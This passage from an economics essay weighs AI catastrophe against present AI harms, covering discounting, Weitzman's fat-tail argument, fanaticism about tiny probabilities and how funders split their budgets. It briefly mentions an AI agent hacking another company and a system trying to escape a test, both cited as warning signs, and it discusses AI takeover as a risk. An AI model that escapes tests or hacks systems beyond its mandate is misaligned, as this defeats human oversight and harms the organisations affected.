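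Other explanations seem more natural. Andrews and Farboodi mention one in which AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less. The translator is an example, since a worker who fears for her job has good reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in whose model growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

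Uncertainty about growth can also hold rates down. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from AI investment that long-run growth will average about 7% a year, but with so much uncertainty that the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point. Without that uncertainty, the Ramsey formula would imply a rise of about five points.

Chow and colleagues allow for two more cases in which growth need not raise interest rates. AI might keep inventing new products that make extra spending worthwhile, or people might care only about how much they consume compared with others. Either would also weaken the case for growth discounting, because an extra dollar would still be valuable to people who were already rich.

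Central bankers disagree too. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

Low rates are therefore weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, but they still matter to a funder thinking of waiting. At 2.75% a year after inflation, a dollar invested safely grows to $1.31 in ten years. A planner who discounts losses in 2036 at 20% a year has to explain why she isn't borrowing as much as she can at under 3%.

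### Growing first and buying safety later

The AI equivalent of Nordhaus's ramp would be to let companies build quickly, then use the wealth they create to pay for safety and help the people they have harmed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, makes the best case for this. Jones summarizes the paper as suggesting that people may now have technology advanced enough to be very dangerous without being rich enough to spend what safety requires. Faster growth would shorten that period. It would also make people more willing to pay for safety, for the same reason that v rises with income.

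Whether faster growth lowers the total risk depends on what causes the danger. Suppose that at normal speed humanity would need 50 years to get through a dangerous stage of technology, developing one new system a year, and faster growth would cut this to 25 years.

| Source of the danger | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Each year at this stage carries a 0.2% risk | 9.5% | 4.9% |
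| Each new system carries a 0.2% risk | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Each new system carries a 0.2% risk, or 0.5% if developers rush | 9.5% | 22% |

The first row fits nuclear weapons fairly well, because the danger continues as long as the weapons exist and nobody has found a way to make them safe. Alignment failure looks more like the other two, since the danger comes from building and releasing a system that nobody fully understands. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise the risk if it is itself dangerous or if policy is bad enough.

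Where the growth comes from also matters. A country can get rich by making steel and clean up its air afterwards. But Jones points out in "The A.I. Dilemma" that the AI futures in which living standards rise most are also the ones in which extinction seems most likely. If the same systems bring both the wealth and the danger, people will not be rich before they have to deal with the danger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) recommends nearly the reverse of a ramp for safety. In its model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it cannot easily go back. The paper finds that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people learn that the technology is safe. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity and is large enough, a technology that improves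 faster should be adopted more slowly.

Suppose a new AI system will bring $10 billion of benefits if it is safe and do $30 billion of permanent damage if it isn't, and there is a 20% chance that it isn't. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $30 billion = $2 billion

on average, so it passes a cost-benefit test. Now suppose that waiting a year would cost $1 billion of the benefits but show whether the system is safe. The developer would then release it only if it was, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × $9 billion, or $7.2 billion. If the year taught the developer nothing, waiting would be worth only $1.2 billion, and it would be better to release the system at once.

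The case for delay therefore depends on what people can learn in the meantime. Slow adoption gives regulators a good chance to discover that a chatbot harms teenagers or that a hiring program rejects women, because these harms show up while few people use the product. Slow adoption protects less reliably against a loss of control. Chow and colleagues note that Acemoglu and Lensman's model covers disasters short of extinction. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible and think developers could not rely on trial and error. Weaker systems can give some warning, as the agent that hacked another company in 2026 did, but only if stronger ones fail in similar ways.

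A short pause may also achieve little. Houlden considers a six-month delay to an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the delay lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, it is worthwhile in only a few of his cases, all with a low η. In the rest, the loss from postponing the growth outweighs the gain in safety. To justify a delay, a funder has to show that it would reduce the risk by much more than that.

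Some spending can wait. A government could pay workers who lose their jobs in 2040 out of the wealth AI has created by then, if it is willing to tax that wealth. But a translator who lost half her income this year needs money before AI creates that wealth. Safety research also has to come before the systems it is meant to make safe. Because the research takes years to produce results, a funder who expects those systems in the 2030s has to pay for much of it now.

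## Whether a small chance of catastrophe should dominate the calculation

Discounting makes a loss manageable only if the loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss from some dangers may have no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. If he is right, a planner who discounts at Nordhaus's 5.5% has as much reason for alarm as one who discounts at Stern's 1.4%.

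### How ignorance fattens the tail

Suppose a planner believes that the possible damage from warming follows a bell curve. If she knows how spread out the curve is, an outcome five standard deviations worse than the average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. In practice she has to estimate the spread from past observations or scientific studies, and a small sample could easily have come from a wider curve than she estimates. When she averages over all the spreads that fit her evidence, the resulting curve has more probability at the extremes. With only ten observations, the same outcome has a chance of about one in 3,700.

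More observations thin the tail, but no finite number makes it as thin as the original bell curve's. Extreme outcomes are so rare that most evidence is about ordinary ones. The planner can avoid this thicker tail only if she already has strong reasons, such as a law of physics, to believe the spread can't be very large.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two probability curves for how much the world will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C, the outcomes scientists know most about. The outcome that would matter most is warming of 10 °C or more. Its probability is 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve, which is 20,000 times the thin-tailed curve's seven in ten million.

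### When the expected loss has no limit

A simplified version of the theorem needs only one integral. Suppose that a catastrophe reduces consumption to 1/k of today's level, so that people have a tenth of what they have now if k is 10. Let the probability density of k be proportional to k^−(a+1), where a lower value of a means a fatter tail. To people who have become that poor, an extra dollar is worth k^η times as much as it is today. The average value of one extra dollar, delivered for certain to the future, is then proportional to

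∫ k^η × k^−(a+1) dk = ∫ k^(η−a−1) dk

with k running from 1 to infinity. As k rises, the disaster becomes less likely but each dollar becomes more valuable. If η is less than a, the probability falls fast enough to keep the total finite. If η is equal to a or greater, the total is infinite.

The table sets η at 2 and shows what happens as the planner includes worse and worse disasters.

| Worst disaster included | Average value of a dollar, a = 1.5 | Average value of a dollar, a = 3 |
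|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls to 1/10 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Consumption falls to 1/100 | 27 | 2.97 |
| Consumption falls to 1/10,000 | 297 | 3 |
| Consumption falls to 1/1,000,000 | 2,997 | 3 |

When a is 3, an analyst can ignore any disaster worse than a fall to 1/100 and still get nearly the right answer, but when a is 1.5, no cutoff is extreme enough for her to safely ignore the disasters beyond it.

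Pure time preference doesn't make the result finite. At 1.5% a year, a benefit 200 years away keeps about 5% of its weight, and 5% of an infinite amount is still infinite. Weitzman's own version of the theorem is more extreme than the simplified one. The unknown spread applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail so fat that any η above zero gives an infinite result.

He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on cutting emissions. To get a finite answer, he borrowed the idea of the value of a statistical life and extended it to civilization as a whole. Suppose that survival is worth L years of consumption to each person, and that the chance of catastrophe is q. With an η of 2, the largest share of a year's consumption that people should give up to remove the danger is

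qL / (1 + qL)

If L is 1,000 and q is 0.5%, the answer is 5/6, or the 83% that Weitzman reports. If L is 100, roughly his figure for an ordinary life, the answer drops to 33%. The infinity is gone, but the result now depends on L, which nobody knows how to measure. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) asks whether the value of a civilization is more than the sum of the values of the lives in it.

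Frank also describes a test of whether the discount rate still matters once a model includes fat tails. In 2011 the economist Simon Dietz ran a climate model called PAGE, allowing losses of up to 99% of consumption. With a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1, a tonne of carbon dioxide did $445 of damage on average if emissions continued unchecked. With a δ of 1.5% and an η of 3, it did $346. Discounting still made a difference, but far less than the tenfold gap in carbon prices Nordhaus found when he put Stern's values into his own model. Part of the reason is that a high η also gives enormous weight to futures in which people are destitute.

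### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus thought the theorem had implausible implications. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under the usual formula for wellbeing, with η above 1, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20 or far smaller. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to believe that one should.

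He also specified that the theorem holds only if consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as it does, and the tail is fat enough that this value rises faster than the probability falls. Even then, the theorem concerns how bad the future might be and does not directly determine policy. If no affordable measure could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes would give a planner no reason to choose one measure over another.

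To estimate how fat the tail of economic disasters is, Nordhaus collected figures on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods. For all these disasters together, he estimated that a was about 4.2, well above an η of 2. For falls of more than 70%, the estimate was only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the worst disasters could well have a tail fat enough for the theorem. (Nordhaus writes that if a were 3, η would have to be at least 4, but by the formula above an η of 3 is enough.) The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which other countries could still trade with and send aid to, so they are weak evidence about a collapse of the whole world economy.

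In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the economist Pindyck (2010) rejects the assumption that a dollar can become infinitely valuable. He reasons that near-zero consumption usually means death, and that people put a high but finite value on avoiding death. In his model, T degrees of warming reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of what it would otherwise have been. He compares two probability curves for warming, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed, that both give about a 10% chance of 4.5 °C or more, and he assumes that an extra dollar stops becoming more valuable beyond some temperature. The table uses his formulas, with η set at 2 and the value of a dollar without warming set at 1.

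| A dollar stops gaining value at | Average value, fat tail | Average value, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C (consumption down 86%) | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| 10 °C (down 91%) | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15 °C (down 94%) | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Never | Infinite | 13.0 |

If the limit comes at 6 °C, the thin-tailed curve gives the stronger reason to act, because it assigns a higher probability to the moderate warming that does most of the damage. Pindyck concludes that a planner needs to know the whole range of outcomes and how bad each would be, not just whether the tail is fat or thin.

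Weitzman replied that infinity was "a side show". He was more concerned that the answer changes easily when an economist makes a different guess about extremes nobody has observed. Pindyck's model supports him. Raising the temperature limit from 6 °C to 15 °C nearly doubles the value of a dollar when the tail is fat, and no evidence shows which limit is right.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) reviews the criticisms and finds that most can be answered. Some economists had pointed out that the theorem gives an infinite value only to the first dollar sent to the future. Once enough money has arrived, nobody there is close to zero consumption, and another dollar is worth a normal amount. Millner answers that this works only if the money is certain to arrive, which no climate policy can guarantee. Others had argued that temperatures can't rise without limit.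 He answers that the expected loss is still infinite if η is 1 or more and there is any chance of reaching a temperature at which consumption hits zero.

The criticism that holds up concerns the formula for wellbeing. Millner thinks that economists use it mainly because it is convenient, and that it was never suitable for consumption near zero. A slightly different formula gives finite answers even with fat tails. If wellbeing has both a floor and a ceiling, events below some probability no longer affect which policy ranks best. But someone still has to decide how bad the end of a society would be. Millner also shows that if a few people are extremely averse to risk, society's total loss can be infinite even when each person's is finite. A sample survey of what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe could easily miss them.

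### What changes when the danger is AI

Both sides mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman's list of possible rivals to climate change includes "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus's includes "robotic enslavement". Weitzman examined two rivals, asteroid strikes and genetically modified crops, and thought climate change was worse because people knew more about the other two. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, and evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes, few of which spread.

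Weitzman's premise, that people must judge the scale of the damage from very little evidence, fits AI at least as well as it fits warming. No AI system has ever caused an extinction, so there is no record from which to estimate how often that happens, and no earlier species built machines more capable than itself. Climate scientists at least have 800,000 years of ice cores and a good understanding of the physics.

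His conclusion doesn't carry over so easily to AI. In his simplest model, the infinite loss comes from survivors who need each extra dollar more and more as they become poorer. Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to imagine consumption falling to zero without a change in population. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to need the dollar, and the planner has to count the loss in lives. If only people now alive count, the loss can't exceed about eight billion deaths, so the planner needs only the probability that everyone dies, not the shape of the tail beyond that point.

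Uncertainty about that probability also has a much milder effect than uncertainty about the scale of climate damage. Suppose a planner thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. She should use the average, 5.05%, which gives an expected loss of about 400 million lives, the same as if she were certain the chance was 5.05%. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, uncertainty about the spread can turn a finite expected loss into an infinite one.

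If the possible loss has a ceiling, very small risks no longer dominate the budget. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Bednets could save that many people for $32 million, at $4,000 a life. Spending $1 billion to remove the risk would therefore be a mistake if the money could go to bednets instead. It would be worth spending $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of extinction, because the expected loss is 80 million lives.

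Some AI disasters would be closer to what Weitzman had in mind. If AI systems wrecked power grids, banks and supply chains without killing everyone, the survivors might be extremely poor, and a planner would have to consider how far their consumption could fall. Even then, people die once their consumption drops below what they need to live on, so the loss to those now alive has a limit.

### One in a million times 10^16

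The limit disappears for a longtermist who counts everyone who might ever live. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction would then save, on average,

10^−6 × 10^16 = 10^10 lives

That is ten billion, more than the world's present population. On this reasoning, no project for people now alive could compete, even one certain to save them all. If someone objected that the true figure was one in a billion, a longtermist could point to the larger populations that space settlement might allow.

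Many people think a tiny chance of a huge benefit shouldn't always outweigh everything else. If it did, a stranger could take anyone's savings by promising to use magic to save 10^30 lives. Even if there were only a one in 10^20 chance that he was telling the truth, paying him would save ten billion lives on average.

Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism", and Hayden Wilkinson argues for it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments starts from the idea that it seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a much larger benefit. Suppose a project is certain to save one life, and each step lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current level while multiplying the number of lives it would save by ten. After about 1,400 steps, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a million. If every step was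 an improvement, the last project must be better than the first.

Wilkinson also argues that anyone who refuses to go this far ends up with strange priorities too. If the total good in the world has a ceiling, the value of saving more lives depends on how close the world already is to it. A donor might then have to find out how well people lived in an ancient civilization before choosing a charity today.

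Bradley Monton disagrees in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people may ignore probabilities below some threshold. But the threshold is hard to set. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which would rule out the one-in-a-million case. Monton's own threshold is about one in two quadrillion, which would rule out the stranger with magic powers but not the longtermist's argument.

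Ignoring small risks one at a time is also dangerous when there are many of them. If AI companies released a million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would cause it would be about 63%. A regulator who applied Buffon's threshold to each release would approve them all. She could apply it to the whole series instead, but then her decision would depend on how she grouped the risks, and no grouping is obviously correct.

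Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every response to this problem has a drawback. They call someone reckless if she accepts every step in a series like Wilkinson's and the conclusion, because she will give up a guaranteed benefit for an almost non-existent chance of a larger one. Someone who stops partway is timid, because at some point she must refuse even a slightly lower chance of success, however much larger the benefit becomes. The remaining option is to accept each step but deny that the last project is better than the first. Someone who does this can prefer B to A and C to B, yet prefer A to C, so she has no consistent ranking of the projects.

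Putting a ceiling on losses, as Pindyck does, is a form of timidity. A ceiling is much easier to defend when it represents the deaths of everyone now alive than when it implies that a trillion future deaths are barely worse than a billion. All three options seem hard to accept, and it would be rash to base a whole AI budget on any one of them.

Much of the dispute becomes irrelevant if the risk of extinction from AI is several per cent, as many of the researchers who give estimates believe. At 5%, the expected loss is 400 million people now alive, without counting future generations. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower the chance of extinction by one in 2,000 and save four million of those people on average. That is well above the one in 10,000 below which Buffon thought a chance could be ignored.

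Small probabilities remain a problem for individual donors. If the programme costs $1 billion, a donor who gives $100 lowers the chance of extinction by only about one in 20 billion. She might reasonably say that this is too small to think about, but the same could be said of a single vote in a national election or one household's emissions. It seems more sensible for her to ask whether the whole programme is worth funding, and then to contribute her share.

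### Catastrophes on the other side

Weitzman warned that remedies can have fat tails too. Buried carbon dioxide might escape, for example, and he wanted governments to weigh this possibility against the danger from warming. Policies meant to prevent an AI catastrophe need the same scrutiny, because some could cause or prolong other disasters.

Slowing AI down might delay cures, and Bostrom weighed that loss against the danger of launching superintelligence too early. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths a year, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,300, to save as many lives as were lost. (This treats all deaths alike, although many people who die for lack of a cure are old, and extinction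 would also kill children.) Someone who thinks a year of safety research could reduce the risk from 5% to 4% should clearly accept the delay. If the whole risk is one in a million, even eliminating it wouldn't justify the delay on these terms.

Strict control of AI could also concentrate power. A government that allowed only one or two laboratories to build advanced systems would have fewer laboratories to inspect, but whoever controlled them might become impossible to remove. A permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe, so longtermists can't dismiss it as minor. Suppose a licensing law lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by two in a million. If such a dictatorship would destroy half the value of the future, the two effects cancel out.

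Nobody can estimate probabilities that small well enough to tell which effect is larger. Multiplying them by 10^16 makes the stakes enormous in both directions without showing which choice is better. Researchers are more likely to find evidence about larger probabilities. They can test safeguards on existing AI systems, and political scientists can study how governments have used emergency powers. A funder can also look for work that reduces one danger without making another worse. For example, better methods for checking an AI system's goals need not put anyone new in charge of it.

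### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

AI is also only one of several possible global disasters. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider a society that faces many, including nuclear and biological terrorism, highly contagious viruses and climate change. They show that even if preventing each one, considered alone, would be worth the cost, it may be wrong to prevent them all.

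Pindyck had earlier given an extreme example, in which a society faces twelve possible catastrophes and would give up 10% of GDP to prevent any one of them, but can't give up 120% of GDP to prevent all twelve. Projects can compete with each other well before the money runs out. Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 8% of today's consumption, so that each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. With an η of 2, the best choice is to prevent only two of the twelve. After paying for those two, people have 84% of their consumption left, and giving up another 8% would reduce their wellbeing by more than a third project would increase it.

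Other catastrophes raise the value of preventing any particular disaster, because they make the future poorer on average, and poorer people lose more wellbeing from each further dollar of damage. Pindyck expects the opposing effect on the budget to be stronger unless there are only a few catastrophes to deal with.

Whether a government has to weigh AI against other catastrophic risks depends on how much it would spend on each. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against global catastrophes would cost about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.13% of American GDP. The government could fund twelve packages of that size with less than 2% of GDP, and the last would be hardly more painful to fund than the first. But in Jones's published model, optimal spending on AI risk alone is 15.8% of GDP, and six programmes of that size would take almost all of GDP. A government considering spending on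 that scale would have to compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change before deciding how much to spend on any of them.

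## Whether present harms and long-term risks compete for the same resources

A foundation that spends a dollar on making chatbots safer for teenagers can't spend the same dollar on controlling future AI systems, so in that sense the two causes always compete. But one may lose very little when the other gains, and some measures help both.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A funder does the most good with a fixed budget by dividing it so that the last dollar spent on each cause does equal good. If the last dollar spent on present harms did more good than the last dollar spent on long-term risk, she could do more good by moving a dollar from long-term risk to present harms.

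To turn this rule into a division, she has to know how quickly returns fall. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic. Each doubling of the money spent on a cause then adds the same amount of good, and the last dollar does half as much as it did before the doubling. If x goes to present harms, y goes to long-term risk, and long-term benefits have a weight of w, the total good is

ln x + w × ln y

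Suppose a budget is split between present harms, which get x dollars, and long-term risk, which gets y dollars and is given w times the weight. If the last dollar does 1/x of good when spent on present harms and w/y when spent on long-term risk, the best split makes these amounts equal. They are equal when y is w times x, so long-term risk should get w/(1 + w) of the budget.

Suppose the funder uses Nordhaus's discount rate of 5.5% and finds the two causes equally productive, so she gives each 50%. If she switches to Stern's 1.4%, a benefit ten years away counts for about 1.5 times as much as before, and the long-term share rises to 60%. If the benefit is 100 years away, it counts for 53 times as much, and the share rises to 98%. The table also shows the shares if returns fall more slowly or more quickly.

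| Doubling the spending cuts the value of the last dollar by | Long-term share, benefits in 10 years | Long-term share, benefits in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 69% | 99.96% |
| 50% (logarithmic) | 60% | 98% |
| 75% | 55% | 88% |

These shares are for losses of money. For losses of wellbeing, only pure time preference (δ) changes, and with logarithmic returns the long-term share rises to 53% for benefits in ten years and 80% for benefits in 100. Extinction in ten years also destroys all the later years, so moving from Nordhaus's δ to Stern's makes the present value of that loss about 17 times as large and raises the share to 94%.

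Getting the division slightly wrong does little damage. If 60% of a funder's money should go to long-term risk and she splits it equally, she loses as much as if her budget had shrunk by 2%. If 98% should go to long-term risk, an equal split is as bad as a 45% budget cut.

How much each cause achieves per dollar affects the division of money between them in the same way as the discount rate. The guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the extinction risk could easily be 100 times too high, and an error that large matters more than the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates over a century.

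Present harms can receive a smaller share of the budget without receiving less money. If their share falls from 50% to 40%, they receive as much as before if the budget grows by 25%. If their share falls from 50% to 2%, the budget has to be 25 times as large. So how worry about extinction affects present victims depends partly on how much new money it brings in.

### Where the money comes from

Donors are spending much more on long-term AI safety than they were a few years ago. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists 13 funders whose donations total about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic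 risks, so some of it may go to dangers other than AI.

Around 2020 the same foundation spent less than $30 million a year on AI risk. If returns are logarithmic and the opportunities have stayed the same, the last dollar it spent in 2025 did less than a thirteenth as much good as the last dollar it spent around 2020. The opportunities have probably improved, since researchers can now study systems that did not exist in 2020, but the argument that hardly anyone funds this work is out of date.

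On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a project that covers labour, education, democracy, security and the arts, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists some of the recipients, including Student Defense, which is writing guidance for colleges that adopt AI, and TechEquity, which wants to hold technology companies responsible for their economic effects. Each received $500,000.

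Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. These are far from the only sources of money, though if they were, and both causes were equally productive, a new donor should give everything to present harms until the totals were equal. Governments also pay for consumer protection and retraining, and AI companies pay for both content moderation and alignment research. Nobody seems to have added up the total spending on either cause.

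The two groups of foundations also get their money from different sources. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who have long cared about catastrophic risks, and there is no sign that they would otherwise have given it to TechEquity. Direct competition is more likely where one organisation funds both causes. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The foundation's AI resilience programme covers biological and cyber threats, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list, so outsiders couldn't tell how much would go to work on young people.

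Money can also pass from one cause to the other. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it now donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets. It does this to keep its policy grants free of financial interest in those companies. It expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If the shares keep their value, money that first funded work on AI can later fund malaria prevention.

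### The distraction argument

Many critics worry more about competition for attention than for money. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and a newspaper has one front page. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial as an example of this complaint: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

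They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

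This evidence shows that politicians kept working on present harms, but not whether they did as much as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about biased software might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about loss of control might think this useless and want the effort to go elsewhere. They also accept that the British government's 2023 AI summit emphasised existential risk, though they think that was natural for an international meeting. They are not neutral observers, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

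The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report a more direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

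Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

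One result did support the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and could easily have been chance.

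These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and weaker still about budgets and laws, because a senator with time to push only one bill through has to choose between risks, while a survey respondent can rate them all ten out of ten.

Public concern may have little influence on how officials divide their attention between present AI harms and long-term risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that about 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI, yet the public ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When voters give an issue low priority, officials and lobbyists have more influence over the outcome. Officials could therefore shift their attention without any change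 in the polls.

Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger protection against catastrophe, but they advise campaigners to talk about present harms. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025. On this view, concern about present victims creates political demand that can also produce laws against catastrophe. But parents who want age limits on chatbots may be satisfied once they get them, and age limits do nothing to keep a future system under human control.

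### Cutting emissions and adapting to warming

Climate policy also has to divide money between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. Cutting emissions mostly helps people decades from now, wherever they live. Adaptation, such as building sea walls or growing crops that survive drought, helps particular places and often starts to work within a few years.

Poor countries get far less money for climate adaptation than they need. International public funding for it fell from $28 billion in 2022 to $26 billion in 2023, according to Capacity4dev's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025), a summary of United Nations figures. Developing countries will need between $310 billion and $365 billion a year by 2035. Yet Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation* shows that total climate finance from rich countries rose in 2023. A larger total therefore doesn't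 guarantee more money for each use, though a fall in one year doesn't prove that the money went to emissions cuts instead.

The next international target has the same problem. Rich countries have agreed to provide at least $300 billion a year by 2035, but the target covers both uses without saying how to divide the money. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* points out that adaptation will get only part of it. Even the full $300 billion would not meet the need for adaptation, which inflation could raise to between $440 billion and $520 billion by then. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for "a fair, predictable share for adaptation", IISD (2025) reports.

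AI funders could guarantee a minimum share in the same way, and they would lose less by doing so than they might expect. If the funder who thinks 98% of her budget should go to long-term risk reserves 10% for present harms instead of 2%, then with logarithmic returns she loses as much, by her own values, as if her budget had shrunk by about 5%. Gaining the support of people who would otherwise oppose her may be worth that loss.

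Some climate projects both limit warming and protect people from its effects, and Carbon Brief counts these in a separate "cross-cutting" category. A mangrove forest, for example, stores carbon and weakens storm surges. Other measures help with one aim and hinder the other. A coal-powered air conditioner protects an elderly man from this summer's heat but adds to the heat of later summers.

### Measures that serve both causes

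People on both sides of the AI dispute already ask for some of the same laws. The "stochastic parrots" critics want companies to label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products do. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of work on existential risk, lists labelling requirements and liability laws among his priorities, along with off-switches and speed limits on AI development. The table compares five measures.

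| Measure | Against present harms | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals which products hurt people | Gives early warning if companies must report near misses |
| Independent audits | Can find bias and dangerous advice | Can find weak security and a tendency to break rules |
| Liability | Works well if the company can pay | Works badly for very large disasters |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Helps directly | Does nothing |
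| Research on supervising AI more capable than people | Does little | Helps directly |

Suppose an audit programme costs $10 million and prevents $6 million of present harm and $6 million of expected long-term loss. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but an agency responsible for consumers and one responsible for catastrophic risk would each reject the programme because each would count only its own $6 million. Separate budgets can therefore be wasteful even when both agencies calculate correctly.

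Whether a measure helps with both present harms and long-term risks depends on its details. If a reporting law applies only when somebody has died or lost money, a company can stay silent about a system that tried to escape from a test and failed. An auditor who knows how to compare rejection rates for men and women may not know how to test whether a model will disobey instructions.

Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows beyond what a company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

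AI has equivalents of the coal-powered air conditioner too. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outside researchers can examine the model for bias, but criminals can also download it and remove its safeguards.

### Two research communities and a disputed label

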